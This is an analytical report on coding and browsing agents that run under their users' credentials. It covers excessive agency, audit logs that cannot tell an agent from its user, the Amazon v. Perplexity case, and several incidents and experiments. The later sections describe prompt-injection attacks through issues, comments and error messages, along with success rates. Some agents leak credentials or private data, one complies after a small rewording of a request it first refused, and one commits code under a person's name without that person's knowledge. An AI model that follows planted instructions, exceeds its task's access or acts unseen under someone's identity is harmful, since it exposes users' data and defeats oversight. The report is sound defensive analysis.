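In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also handles administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee gets information that the company's access rules bar them from seeing.

Security guidance treats this as a serious fault. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of risks in language model applications, gives the "generic high-privileged identity" as an example of excessive permissions. Excessive agency is sixth on the 2025 list and third on the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Microsoft's *How we built an enterprise-grade multi-agent system that preserves user identity* describes how agents on a shared account bypass row-level security, the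 database rules that limit which rows each person can see. Users may then see data they should not, just by asking for it. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises that an agent should act with the permissions of the specific user it is serving.

The formal condition explains why that advice works. If the agent has exactly Dana's permissions and Dana is the one asking, the condition can never hold, because the agent can reach only what she can reach. The company gets this protection from the access rules it already has, an advantage that critics of impersonation sometimes overlook.

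The protection fails, however, when someone other than the credentials' owner uses the agent. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare worries about a colleague who has access to patient data, builds an agent and then shares it. Anyone who can use that agent then has access to the patient data, so the colleague's personal credentials effectively become a shared account.

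The condition also does not cover prompt injection. It concerns an authenticated user who asks for too much, but someone who writes a malicious bug report is not a user. Siu and colleagues class prompt injection as a separate failure, in which the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and takes an action that does not serve the user's task. An agent that follows instructions in a bug report to send out customer data stays within Dana's permissions.

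The user's permissions are therefore a sound upper limit and a poor default. AuthZed's *Agent authorization* gives the example of a chief executive who asks an agent for an analysis of competitors. The executive can also dismiss employees, cancel customer contracts and approve wire transfers, and intends to delegate none of that. If U is what the user may do and T is what the task requires, the agent should get only the overlap:

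U ∩ T

Access to anything in T but outside U would let the agent exceed its user's permissions, which is the problem with a shared account. Full personal credentials create a different excess by granting access to everything in U, including what is outside T. OWASP recommends both limits, advising that agents act "in the context of that specific user, and with the minimum privileges necessary". AWS advises against both reusing a person's credentials and sharing a single service account among several agents, mainly because each makes it hard to tell who did what.

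GitHub already applies part of this rule. When an application acts on GitHub for a user, its token has only the permissions that both the user and the application have. If the application may write to a repository but the user may only read it, the token can only read. This overlap doesn't limit the token to what the current task needs, because whoever registered the application may have chosen its permissions to cover every task it will ever do. GitHub also offers a token for the application alone, which has the application's permissions regardless of the user's. A company that lets many people direct an agent on such a token has the shared-account problem again.

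AuthZed calls it "a more reasonable model" to let an agent do only what both the user's rights and the agent's own limits allow, but objects that this is fragile. An agent that runs customer service under one employee's identity stops working when that employee changes jobs. This objection applies to a permanent agent tied to one person, but much less to an agent that uses a person's identity for an hour-long repair.

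AuthZed also accepts a local coding agent running on the user's own credentials when the user reviews its output before it goes any further. That is reasonable for the code itself, since Dana can read the changes and reject them. But the changes she reviews would not show a deleted database or a copied token, and her review would come too late to prevent either.

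## Why services cannot tell the agent from the user

If Dana's agent runs a query on the production database, the database treats the query as Dana's, because it came with her password. Engineers called this impersonation before coding agents existed. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020), the internet standard RFC 8693, distinguishes it from delegation. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context", so a service that receives the token cannot tell that it is dealing with A. When B delegates to A, B passes some rights to A, but A "still has its own identity separate from B", and everyone involved understands that A is acting on B's behalf.

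The standard allows impersonation in this sense to be limited in scope or duration, or even to a single use. But when an agent has Dana's full personal credentials, nobody can tell the two apart in anything Dana can do.

The standard's version of impersonation also goes through a server, unlike what happens on Dana's laptop. In a token exchange, A asks the server for a new token, and the server can check whether A may act as B before issuing one. Dana's agent uses a token that is already on her disk, so no part of the company's identity system receives any sign that an agent is involved.

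### One task in three logs

Suppose Dana's agent suspects that the test fails because somebody renamed a column in the customer table. The database password in her settings file is out of date, so the agent uses her saved cloud login to fetch the current one. It then reads the table, fixes the source file and pushes the fix to the code host. No control on her laptop stops the agent, though her mandate covered only the last of these steps.

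The three services record the work roughly as follows. The values are invented, but the fields are typical.

| Log | Fields | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud audit log | Account, operation, resource, time, network address, name of the client program | Dana read the database password at 14:02 from the office network, with the cloud's command-line program |
| Database log | Database account, time, network address, and the query text if the company records it | The account in the settings file read the customer table at 14:03 from the office network |
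| Code host log | Account, operation, repository, time, network address | Dana pushed a commit at 14:09 from the office network |

If Dana had typed the commands herself, the entries would probably be identical. The network address is her laptop's either way. The database entry may not even name Dana, because the account listed in a developer's settings file is often shared with their team.

Only the client program's name might differ, since a harness could add its own name in that field. But the client fills in the field itself, and the service can't check it. A harness's requests look like Dana's if it leaves its name out, and Dana could also enter a harness's name.

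To show that the agent acted, each entry would need to name both the person who authorised the work and the particular agent that did it. South asks for both, with the agent identified down to its running instance, which matters if Dana has two agents open at once. If the entry also named the task, an investigator could see that reading the customer table was unrelated to it. The service would also have to be able to verify these fields, for instance because the token itself names both user and agent. Otherwise they would be no more reliable than the name the client gives itself.

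### What git records

Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, stores the names of an author and a committer with each commit (a saved set of changes). The author wrote the change, and the committer recorded it. These can be different people, for example when a maintainer applies someone else's patch. Git normally takes both names from settings on the local machine, so when an agent commits from Dana's laptop, Dana is listed as both author and committer.

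The names on git commits are weak evidence about people too. Anyone can enter Dana's name and email address in their own settings, and git does not check them. The code host does verify the account that pushes the commit, using the credential sent with the push. When Dana's agent pushes, the unverified name and the verified account are both Dana's.

*The Attribution Problem*, by a developer who writes as kody-w, describes a contribution that Claude Code made from a person's account without the person's knowledge. Claude Code wrote 338 lines of code for another developer's open-source project, copied the repository, pushed a branch and submitted the change. The project merged it in January 2026, and the account's owner found out weeks later, when somebody mentioned it. The description of the change included the line "Generated with Claude Code", but the author field, the contributor list and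 the account's activity graph all credited the person. This is one developer's account of one contribution, but it shows that the credited author may be unable to help an investigator because they never knew about the change.

Some agents add a line to the commit message that lists them as a co-author, and GitHub displays such co-authors. This helps an honest team see how much of its code came from agents, but it doesn't prove who did the work. An agent can omit the line, a user can delete it, and a person can add it to work that no agent touched. kody-w also objects that "co-authored" implies a collaboration that did not happen, and would prefer a standard "Generated-By" line that code hosts recognise. That label would be more accurate, but whoever writes the message would still control it.

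A cryptographic signature on the commit is stronger evidence because it proves that the signer had access to a particular key. If Dana's signing key is on her laptop and unlocks without her doing anything, her agent can sign as her. A signature that required her to touch a physical device would be better evidence that she was there, though she might touch it without reading the change.

### What stops working

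Suppose that the company's customer data turns up for sale, and an investigator finds the 14:03 query in the database log. The query may have come from Dana, from her agent through misjudgement or planted text, or from a thief with a copy of the password. The network address may rule out a thief working from elsewhere, but it cannot distinguish Dana from her agent. South calls this "a black hole for accountability and forensics". The company would need to respond differently in each case, by questioning Dana, by finding any planted text and cutting the agent's access, or by replacing every credential on the laptop.

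A service can't enforce rules that apply only to agents when it can't tell them from users. A company might decide that developers may query the production database but agents may not, or that an agent may read at most 100 rows at a time. The database can't apply either rule if every request appears to come from a developer. The company could put the rule in the harness instead, but enforcement would then depend on the settings of every harness on every laptop, and a script that the agent leaves behind would run outside the harness.

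An administrator who notices the agent doing damage may have nothing to revoke except Dana's own access. Revoking it locks Dana out, perhaps just when the company needs her to repair the database. If she has separate tokens for separate programs, the administrator can revoke one, but the agent may find the others. Dana can also stop the agent by shutting down its harness, if she is at her desk and the agent has left nothing running in the background. South wants companies to be able to delete an agent's identity and have every connected system drop its access, but an agent that runs as Dana has no identity of its own to delete.

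Many companies also use software that learns when each account is normally active and how many requests it makes, and raises an alert when the pattern changes. An agent that runs as Dana makes her account's activity much more erratic. If the software flags the agent's work as abnormal, the security team gets alerts about routine repairs and will probably start to ignore them. If the software learns to accept the agent's work, hundreds of rapid requests at three in the morning become normal for Dana's account, and a thief with her password is harder to detect.

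Reviews that require two people can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the company requires a second developer to approve every change before it is merged. Dana's agent submits a change as Dana, and the code host correctly prevents Dana from approving it, so her colleague Sam has to. But Sam's agent handles his review requests and approves the change as Sam. The code host counts two people, although possibly nobody has read the change. Giving Dana's agent a separate account does not solve this by itself and could create another gap. Dana could then approve her own agent's work, and the code host would count the two accounts as two people unless it had a record that the agent was hers.

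### Logs on the user's side

The harness holds some of the missing information. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's coding agents. OpenAI observes that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting, a file changing, or a program trying to open a network connection. The security team still has to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted. Codex can also export logs of the user's prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, tool results, MCP server use, and the network connections that its proxy allowed or blocked.

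OpenAI uses the two kinds together. When security software on a laptop reports that Codex did something unusual, another AI agent reads the Codex logs to find the original request and what followed. It gives its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake, or something that needs escalation. OpenAI sells the product and publishes no figures on how often this analysis is right, but the method is plausible. In Dana's case, the logs would show a request to repair a test and, a few minutes later, a command that read the customer table. By matching the times, an investigator could attribute the 14:03 query to the agent with fair confidence. The company would also want to collect the logs centrally, as OpenAI does, so that nobody can alter them on the laptop afterwards.

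This helps with attribution after an incident, but much less with the other failures. The database has to accept or refuse the query when it arrives, using only the query and the password. The explanation is in a log on another system. If another company runs the service, that company will probably never see the log, since few companies would want to send their developers' prompts to every outside service they use. The harness could label each request as sent by an agent, but the service could not verify the label, and developers who wanted their harness to avoid restrictions would leave it out.

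Even investigators who can see the agent's processes may not be able to tell what happened. Elastic, a security software company, investigated a Mac on which Claude Code ran between 20 and 23 July 2026. Its software recorded which program started which, so the investigators knew much more than a downstream service would. They could see that commands came from shells Claude Code had opened, in sessions where someone had turned off many of the approval prompts.

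On 23 July, those commands repeatedly tried a login page at a temporary public web address until it responded, then sent a user name and password and retrieved a summary of spending. The same session opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet without changing the firewall. It also installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a logout or restart, one of which checked every minute. All of this could be the work of an intruder setting up lasting access, or of an agent asked by a developer to make a small dashboard available from outside the office.

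Elastic did not decide between the two explanations. The tunnel services have both legitimate and criminal users, so the bad reputation of their addresses did little to show which explanation was right. Some of the scripts' status messages were in Russian, which is as consistent with a Russian-speaking developer as with an attacker. Other alerts on the machine were less alarming than they looked. For example, one command printed Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store, which would normally suggest theft, but the product's documentation describes this as expected behaviour.

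Elastic, a vendor, chose this case as an instructive example, so it provides little evidence of how often investigators get stuck. It is useful because the agent was clearly involved, yet process records could not show who wanted the tunnel. The developer's prompts might have shown this, but Elastic's account does not mention them. Elastic advises keeping such alerts at high severity even when a trusted coding agent started the commands, and writing down both explanations when the evidence supports both. This is sensible, but it leaves analysts with a lot of work for each alert.

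Logs like OpenAI's also miss the background jobs, because the harness is not involved once the operating system starts a job by itself. A request from that job would reach a service under the user's credentials while neither the user nor the agent was active.

### When the service can see the application

Many services can already identify the application making a request as well as the account. Under OAuth, a service issues each token to a specific application, so its log can record both the user and the application. The user can also withdraw that application's access without losing their own.

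This is enough for several purposes if three conditions hold: only the agent uses the application, the application can prove its identity with a secret that the user's other programs cannot read, and the agent has no other route to the service. An agent hosted on a vendor's own servers may well meet all three. The service can then restrict the agent or cut it off without affecting the user's own access.

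Dana's agent meets none of them. Her token for the code host belongs to the code host's command-line program, which both she and the agent use, so the log shows the same application for both. Registering a separate application for the agent would help only if the agent also could not access her own token. Otherwise, an agent that is refused under its own name can try again under hers.

The name of an application can also be poor evidence. South criticises MCP for having let any program register with a server and receive an identifier that was not linked to a real developer or organisation. Such an identifier also does not show which model the application uses or which of several running agents sent a request. An MCP server often calls another service, by whatever method its developer chose, so the application identified to the final service may be the MCP server. A trustworthy application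 name would be enough to enforce a rule such as "no agents on this database", but not to find out which of Dana's two open agents read the customer table.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Everyone inside a company has some interest in identifying agents, but on the open web an agent's maker may prefer that services not recognise it. This is the background to *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a lawsuit over a shopping agent that works in its user's logged-in session.

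Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A user who has signed in to Amazon can ask it to find and buy something. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next, but the browser on the user's own computer makes every request to Amazon. Amazon therefore receives requests from a customer's browser, in that customer's session.

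Browsers normally send websites their name and version in a line of text called the user-agent string. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and demanded that it identify its agents openly. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

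Amazon argues that website owners must be able to set the terms on which agents enter their sites. In a later filing, it warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that site owners are best placed to guard against (MLex, 2026). Amazon also had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same appeals court held in 2016 that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly given that company their credentials (Jones Day, 2026).

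Perplexity argues that the Assistant is the user's own helper. It accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", as CX Dive reports, and of caring more about serving advertisements. It also said that users' credentials stay on their devices and never reach its servers, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In court it compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

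Both companies have money at stake. Amazon earns money from what shoppers see on its pages, and it will probably block an agent that identifies itself. That weakens the case for voluntary identification generally, because a service may use the information to exclude a competitor as easily as to protect a customer.

In March 2026 the district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused that order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It overturned the order on 4 August. The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. They relied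 on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not establish that a shopping agent may conceal itself. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges add in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The courts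 had therefore not yet decided whether an agent must identify itself when a site's terms require it.

Amazon meanwhile began blocking Muse, a Meta assistant. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Muse, too, of not identifying itself, and says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use what people share without seeing their passwords.

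Amazon blocked agents that, it says, did not identify themselves, so a large service can sometimes recognise an agent from other signs. Such blocks may not last. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity got round an earlier barrier within 24 hours by updating its browser. A company the size of Amazon can keep responding to such workarounds, but the operator of a small service or an internal database probably can't.

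The ruling may also encourage developers to have agents connect to services from the user's device, which makes the agents harder to recognise. Ropes & Gray advise developers that this design is less likely to raise problems under the hacking law. An agent that connects from its maker's own servers would be easier to identify but would carry more legal risk for its maker.

### Whether the user's responsibility is enough

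If the user is the one accessing the service, the service may not need to tell the agent from the user. Dana chose to run the agent and gave it her access, so the query at 14:03 counts as hers. This rule is simple, gives her a reason to be careful, and stops people from blaming software for what they did themselves. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position on the hacking law, also holds that users operate the tool.

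This argument holds for liability, and for some work that is enough. If Dana reads a repair line by line before submitting it as her own, her colleagues lose little by not knowing who typed it.

A service has to decide whether to allow a request, which is a separate question from who is responsible for any damage. Companies are responsible for what their employees do, but they still give each employee a separate login so they can set different limits for different people, cut off one person's access without affecting the rest, and find out who did what. These are also reasons to give an agent its own login, whoever is responsible for its mistakes.

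The rule is also hard on users who did not know what their agent was doing. The developer who learned weeks later of a contribution made in their name would have been just as surprised by a harmful one. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the Ninth Circuit's ruling affects Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. Such a user might want to show that the agent misread an instruction or that planted text steered it, since either could shift some of the blame to the agent's maker or an attacker. The service's log would not help with this because it would show only the user's name.

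## Attacks that used the access of a coding agent's user

In several cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers or researchers gained access to a developer's data or credentials through an AI agent. It helps to compare whose credential each attack used, how far it reached beyond the task, whether the service could have noticed, and whether a narrower grant would have stopped the harm. Only the Nx attack and the Shai-Hulud worm hit real victims. The other cases are researchers' demonstrations and experiments, which show that an attack works but not how often anyone attempts it.

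### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on people who connect an agent to their GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the security company, set up an account with several private repositories and one public repository, a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent.

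They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, to look at the game's open issues. The agent followed the instructions in the planted issue. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one, where anybody could read it. The pull request included details of the private repositories and the account owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

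heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server worked on the user's account. The task only required reading the issues of one public repository, which anyone can do, so the agent didn't need any access to private data.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who kept the prompts might have noticed a request to open a private repository during a task about a public one, though someone used to approving nearly everything could easily miss it.

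GitHub had little chance of noticing the attack, because an account's owner is allowed to read their private repositories and open a pull request on their public one. Only the sequence of these actions was unusual. Invariant Labs conclude that GitHub could not fix the problem alone, because the server's code worked as designed. In August 2025, GitHub added a partial safeguard that scans the server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as tokens (GitHub, 2025). The scanner would catch a leaked key, but it would probably have let this pull request through, because a salary or a plan to emigrate has no recognisable format.

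Narrower access would have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs suggest a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, and they sell software that enforces it. The rule works well against this attack because strangers can plant text mostly in public repositories, and an agent confined to a public repository has no private code on GitHub to leak. However, the rule hinders work that spans repositories. If the fault in Dana's test turned out to be in a shared library in another repository, her agent would have to stop and she would have to start a new session.

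### The Nx packages

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Nx, a tool for building software, had about six million installs a week. According to the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the attackers stole the project's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in one of its automated workflows, and the malicious packages stayed available for about four hours.

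When a developer installed one, it ran a script under that developer's account. The script searched the machine for sensitive data and tried to use any AI tools it found there. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The upload went through GitHub's command-line program, so it used the victim's saved login.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 uploaded repositories that each contained at least one secret. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian checked them. The report gives 1,079 as the number of developer machines the credentials came from, but Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* notes that some victims had several such repositories because the package ran more than once. However, Wiz also puts the number of users with leaked secrets above 1,700.

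StepSecurity called this the first known malware to use developers' AI command-line tools. But the script already ran as the user and could open any file that an agent could. It collected environment variables and the GitHub and npm tokens without the AI tools. It used Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q only for a further search, in which it ran them with their approval prompts turned off and asked for a list of files likely to be sensitive.

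The script's attempts to use AI tools mostly failed. GitGuardian found that only 95 of the 366 systems where the script targeted an AI tool produced the list. Wiz, which collected data on more than a thousand victims, reports that the AI tools led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals became more common when the attackers reworded the prompt to pose as authorised security testers. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because by default it can read only the project's own directory. Other tools had no working login or no credit left, and many searched only the Nx directory and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

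Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI search contributed. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000, so the agents probably added well under a tenth of the total. Describing the search in words gives an attacker some flexibility, and the unusual method may escape detection, but ordinary search rules would have found most of the same files. Today's agents would presumably search better if they complied with the request.

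The Nx attack is better evidence about what developers keep on their machines than about agents. A coding agent gets access to the tokens and settings files on its user's machine, and the attack showed how much anyone can do with them.

A coding agent can also start hostile code without any decision by its model. In tests described in Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), opening a repository in Codex or Claude Code and marking it as trusted could run code from that repository on the developer's machine before the developer typed a request. Datadog Security Labs advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials.

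### What the stolen tokens opened

Two days after the first leak, the Nx attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 exposed repositories, while Wiz counted over 6,700 across at least 480 accounts. One organisation had more than 700 exposed. GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in the exposed repositories, of which 11,168 were valid, roughly ten times the number of valid credentials in the original leak.

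The two stages looked different to GitHub. In the first, the request to create a repository came from the victim's own machine with the victim's own login, so only the repository's name and contents distinguished it from a legitimate request. The public advisory, OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), told users to check their account's security log for a repository they did not recognise. Their employers often had no such log to check, because the uploads went to personal accounts. Wiz contacted over 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

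In the second stage, the attackers used a script and connected from elsewhere through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Wiz recommends that companies look for one user copying many repositories in a short time. A service is more likely to detect a stolen token than an agent misused on its user's laptop, because requests made with the stolen token no longer come from the user's usual location.

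GitHub removed the uploaded repositories quickly, but removing a copy of a token does not disable it. Wiz found almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still valid more than 24 hours later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. When Wiz wrote its report, nearly 100 of the leaked npm tokens, over 40%, still worked.

The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 spread by stealing npm and GitHub tokens and using them to publish infected versions of the packages its victims maintained. Ganesan identifies the root cause as long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* attributes the campaign's speed to valid tokens and automated build systems.

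Giving coding agents narrower access would have done almost nothing against the Nx script, because the script didn't need the agent. Weaker credentials on the disk would have helped. If the saved GitHub tokens had lacked permission to change a repository's visibility, the attackers could not have used a script to make private repositories public, though they could still have copied whatever the tokens let them read. Ganesan expects the Agent Authenticator, a proposed design that keeps keys in secure hardware, to block the theft entirely because it leaves no credentials on the disk.

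### Secrets that belonged to a build system

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, which all run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds and checks. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, an outsider could hide instructions in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment, and the agent would then publish secrets on GitHub itself, for instance in a log. The attack ran automatically on the first two agents, but for Copilot someone at the target first had to assign it the issue.

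ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, identifies the stolen credentials as the repository's own, which maintainers store for automated builds. No developer's login was involved, so GitHub could tell that a workflow was acting and not a person. That would help an investigator afterwards, but it did not limit what the agent could read.

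A security review requires reading the proposed change and writing comments on it. These agents could also run commands in an environment that contained API keys and access tokens. The harness needs a key to call its model, so some secret probably has to be present, but the agent's commands do not need access to it.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid the researchers $100 and blocked one of the tools used in the attack. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan objects that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools that a security review requires, and that Google's agent kept all its capabilities. According to SecurityWeek, the attack still works in principle against Anthropic's agent if the attacker updates the planted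 text, though Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. However the planted text is worded, an attacker can do much less with an agent that cannot run commands, or whose commands cannot read the secrets.

An automated workflow can also have wider access than most employees. In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed a flaw, which it named GitLost, in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes how an outsider could file an issue on an organisation's public repository and get the agent to leak private code. The agent refused at first but complied after a small change of wording. The attack was much the same as the one on the MCP server a year earlier, but the workflow had standing access to read every repository in the organisation.

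### Agents that gave up stored credentials

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, tested what agents do with the credentials they hold. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes the tests, which used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, use the web and run commands. Users often direct it from their phones through a messaging service such as Telegram. OpenClaw is more a general assistant than a coding agent, but it gets its access in the same ways as coding agents do.

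In the simplest test, the agent had to fill in an enquiry form on an invented pie business's website, which asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent put its whole credential store into the email field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub personal access token. Nobody had asked for the credentials or planted an instruction to reveal them. The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model built without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is poor evidence about the models most companies use.

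Kirk and Daly also tested agents on Anthropic's models. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a helpdesk administrator, retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's password store and passed it to an attacker over Telegram. The user had earlier chosen to always allow access to certain stored items. In another test, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they assumed that the user had given the agent full access to the computer and that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. The agent agreed that sending a login token through the chat would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After the attacker reset the agent, erasing its memory of the conversation, the agent sent an image of the screen.

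In the hijacked-account test, the agent mistook the attacker for its user because the messages came from the user's account. A service makes the same kind of error when it mistakes an agent for the agent's user.

The agents did not always comply. Those running on Claude models often recognised a suspicious request and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. In another test, an agent disclosed a token for a test Gmail account and immediately warned the user to revoke it. Kirk and Daly give no success rates, and Kirk said in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that the team "just started playing around" with OpenClaw before designing its experiments. The tests are best read as examples of possible failures.

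Okta also has an interest in the conclusion, since the same article advertises its product for securing agents and argues that companies like Okta are well placed to solve the problem. The data security company Varonis got a similar result. *Phishing for Lobsters* (Yashar, 2026) describes four Varonis phishing simulations in which an OpenClaw agent leaked mock cloud keys and customer records. Varonis also has an interest in the result, because it sells security products for AI.

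The services whose credentials leaked would have had no sign of the leak until somebody used the credentials. The owner of the pie website would have seen a strange email address, which is what the owner would have intended if they were the attacker.

A narrower grant would have prevented the leak through the form, because an agent that fills in an enquiry form needs none of those credentials. Kirk and Daly make this argument, and it holds whether or not anyone buys Okta's product. A narrower grant would reduce the loss from the hijacked Telegram account but not prevent it, because an attacker who controls the channel can ask for anything the user could.

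### One hostile component and ten developers' agents

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates, for an attack called cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection. Developers often test their work against a component that somebody else runs, such as a backend service. An attacker who controls that component can put instructions in its error messages, which a coding agent has to read to do its job. The attacker has no access to the developer's machine and relies on the agent to act there.

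Fu and colleagues built a small to-do application in four programming languages and gave agents an ordinary repair task. They tested five models against ten attacks, which ranged from collecting the machine's network address to sending out a private key. The agents completed the attacker's action in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%).

Fu and colleagues put identical instructions in a document, a log file and a live error message, and the placement made a large difference. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of trials when the instructions were in the document, 35.6% when they were in the log file and 93.3% when they were in the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent that ignores instructions in a document may therefore still follow them when they appear to explain why its own command failed. Dana's agent would be in the most exposed position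 because its whole task is to find out why a test fails.

In a further experiment, one malicious backend served ten agents, each belonging to a different developer. Each agent was exposed to one of the ten attacks during its normal work, and Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times for each of three models. On average, the backend compromised 84.7% of the agents on GPT-5.4-mini, 98.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.7% on Codestral-2508.

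Fu and colleagues call this percentage the blast radius, but it measures the share of agents affected, not what any one user's credential could reach. An agent that revealed its network address counts the same as one that sent out a private key. In the expected-loss model from "How far one compromise reaches", the result helps estimate the probability that an agent is compromised once it meets a hostile component, but not the resulting damage. It also suggests that compromises can come in groups, since developers who use the same component are exposed to the same attacker.

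The percentages would probably be lower in practice. The secrets were synthetic, the application was a toy, and no person approved any action. The ten-agent experiment used a bare research harness, but Fu and colleagues also ran the attacks on commercial products. The success rate was 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both products completely resisted two of the attacks as originally worded, but milder wording raised the success rate on those to between 33% and 47%. The stolen data went only to test addresses on the local machine, so the experiment did not test whether a network restriction would have blocked it.

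Written warnings were a poor defence. With a general warning about unsafe instructions, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detailed list of forbidden actions reduced this to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable legitimate requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, the detailed list reduced the attack's success rate to 11.3%, but the agent completed only 20.7% of legitimate requests. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, which reviews 142 studies, finds that most proposed defences for coding agents also rely on the model's judgement.

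Narrower credentials would have stopped only some of these attacks. Two of the ten sent out a secret, either a private key for remote logins or the key for the language model, and would have failed if the agent's commands could not read those keys. The other eight needed no such secret. They included installing an untrusted package, deleting records of the agent's work and repeating a test up to 100 times, all of which an agent can do because it runs commands under the user's account. Preventing those requires limits on the commands themselves, such as a sandbox.

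### The answers side by side

| Case | Whose credential | Reach beyond the task | Could the service have noticed? | Would a narrower grant have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, 2025 (demonstration) | The user's | All the user's private repositories, for a task on one public repository | Hardly, because each request was normal for the owner | Yes, a limit to the public repository |
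| Nx, 2025 (real attack) | The developers' own tokens and keys | Installing a package needed none of them | At first only from the uploads, later also from Tor and bulk activity | Not if it applied only to the agent; weaker credentials on disk would have reduced the harm |
| Comment and Control, 2026 (demonstration) | The repository's, stored for automated builds | Keys and tokens that a review did not need to read | GitHub could identify the workflow, but this did not prevent the leak | Probably, by removing commands or hiding secrets from them |
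| Okta's tests, 2026 | A test user's, stored where the agent could read them | In the form test, every stored credential for a task that needed an email address | Not until somebody used a stolen credential | Yes for the form; with a hijacked account it would only limit the loss |
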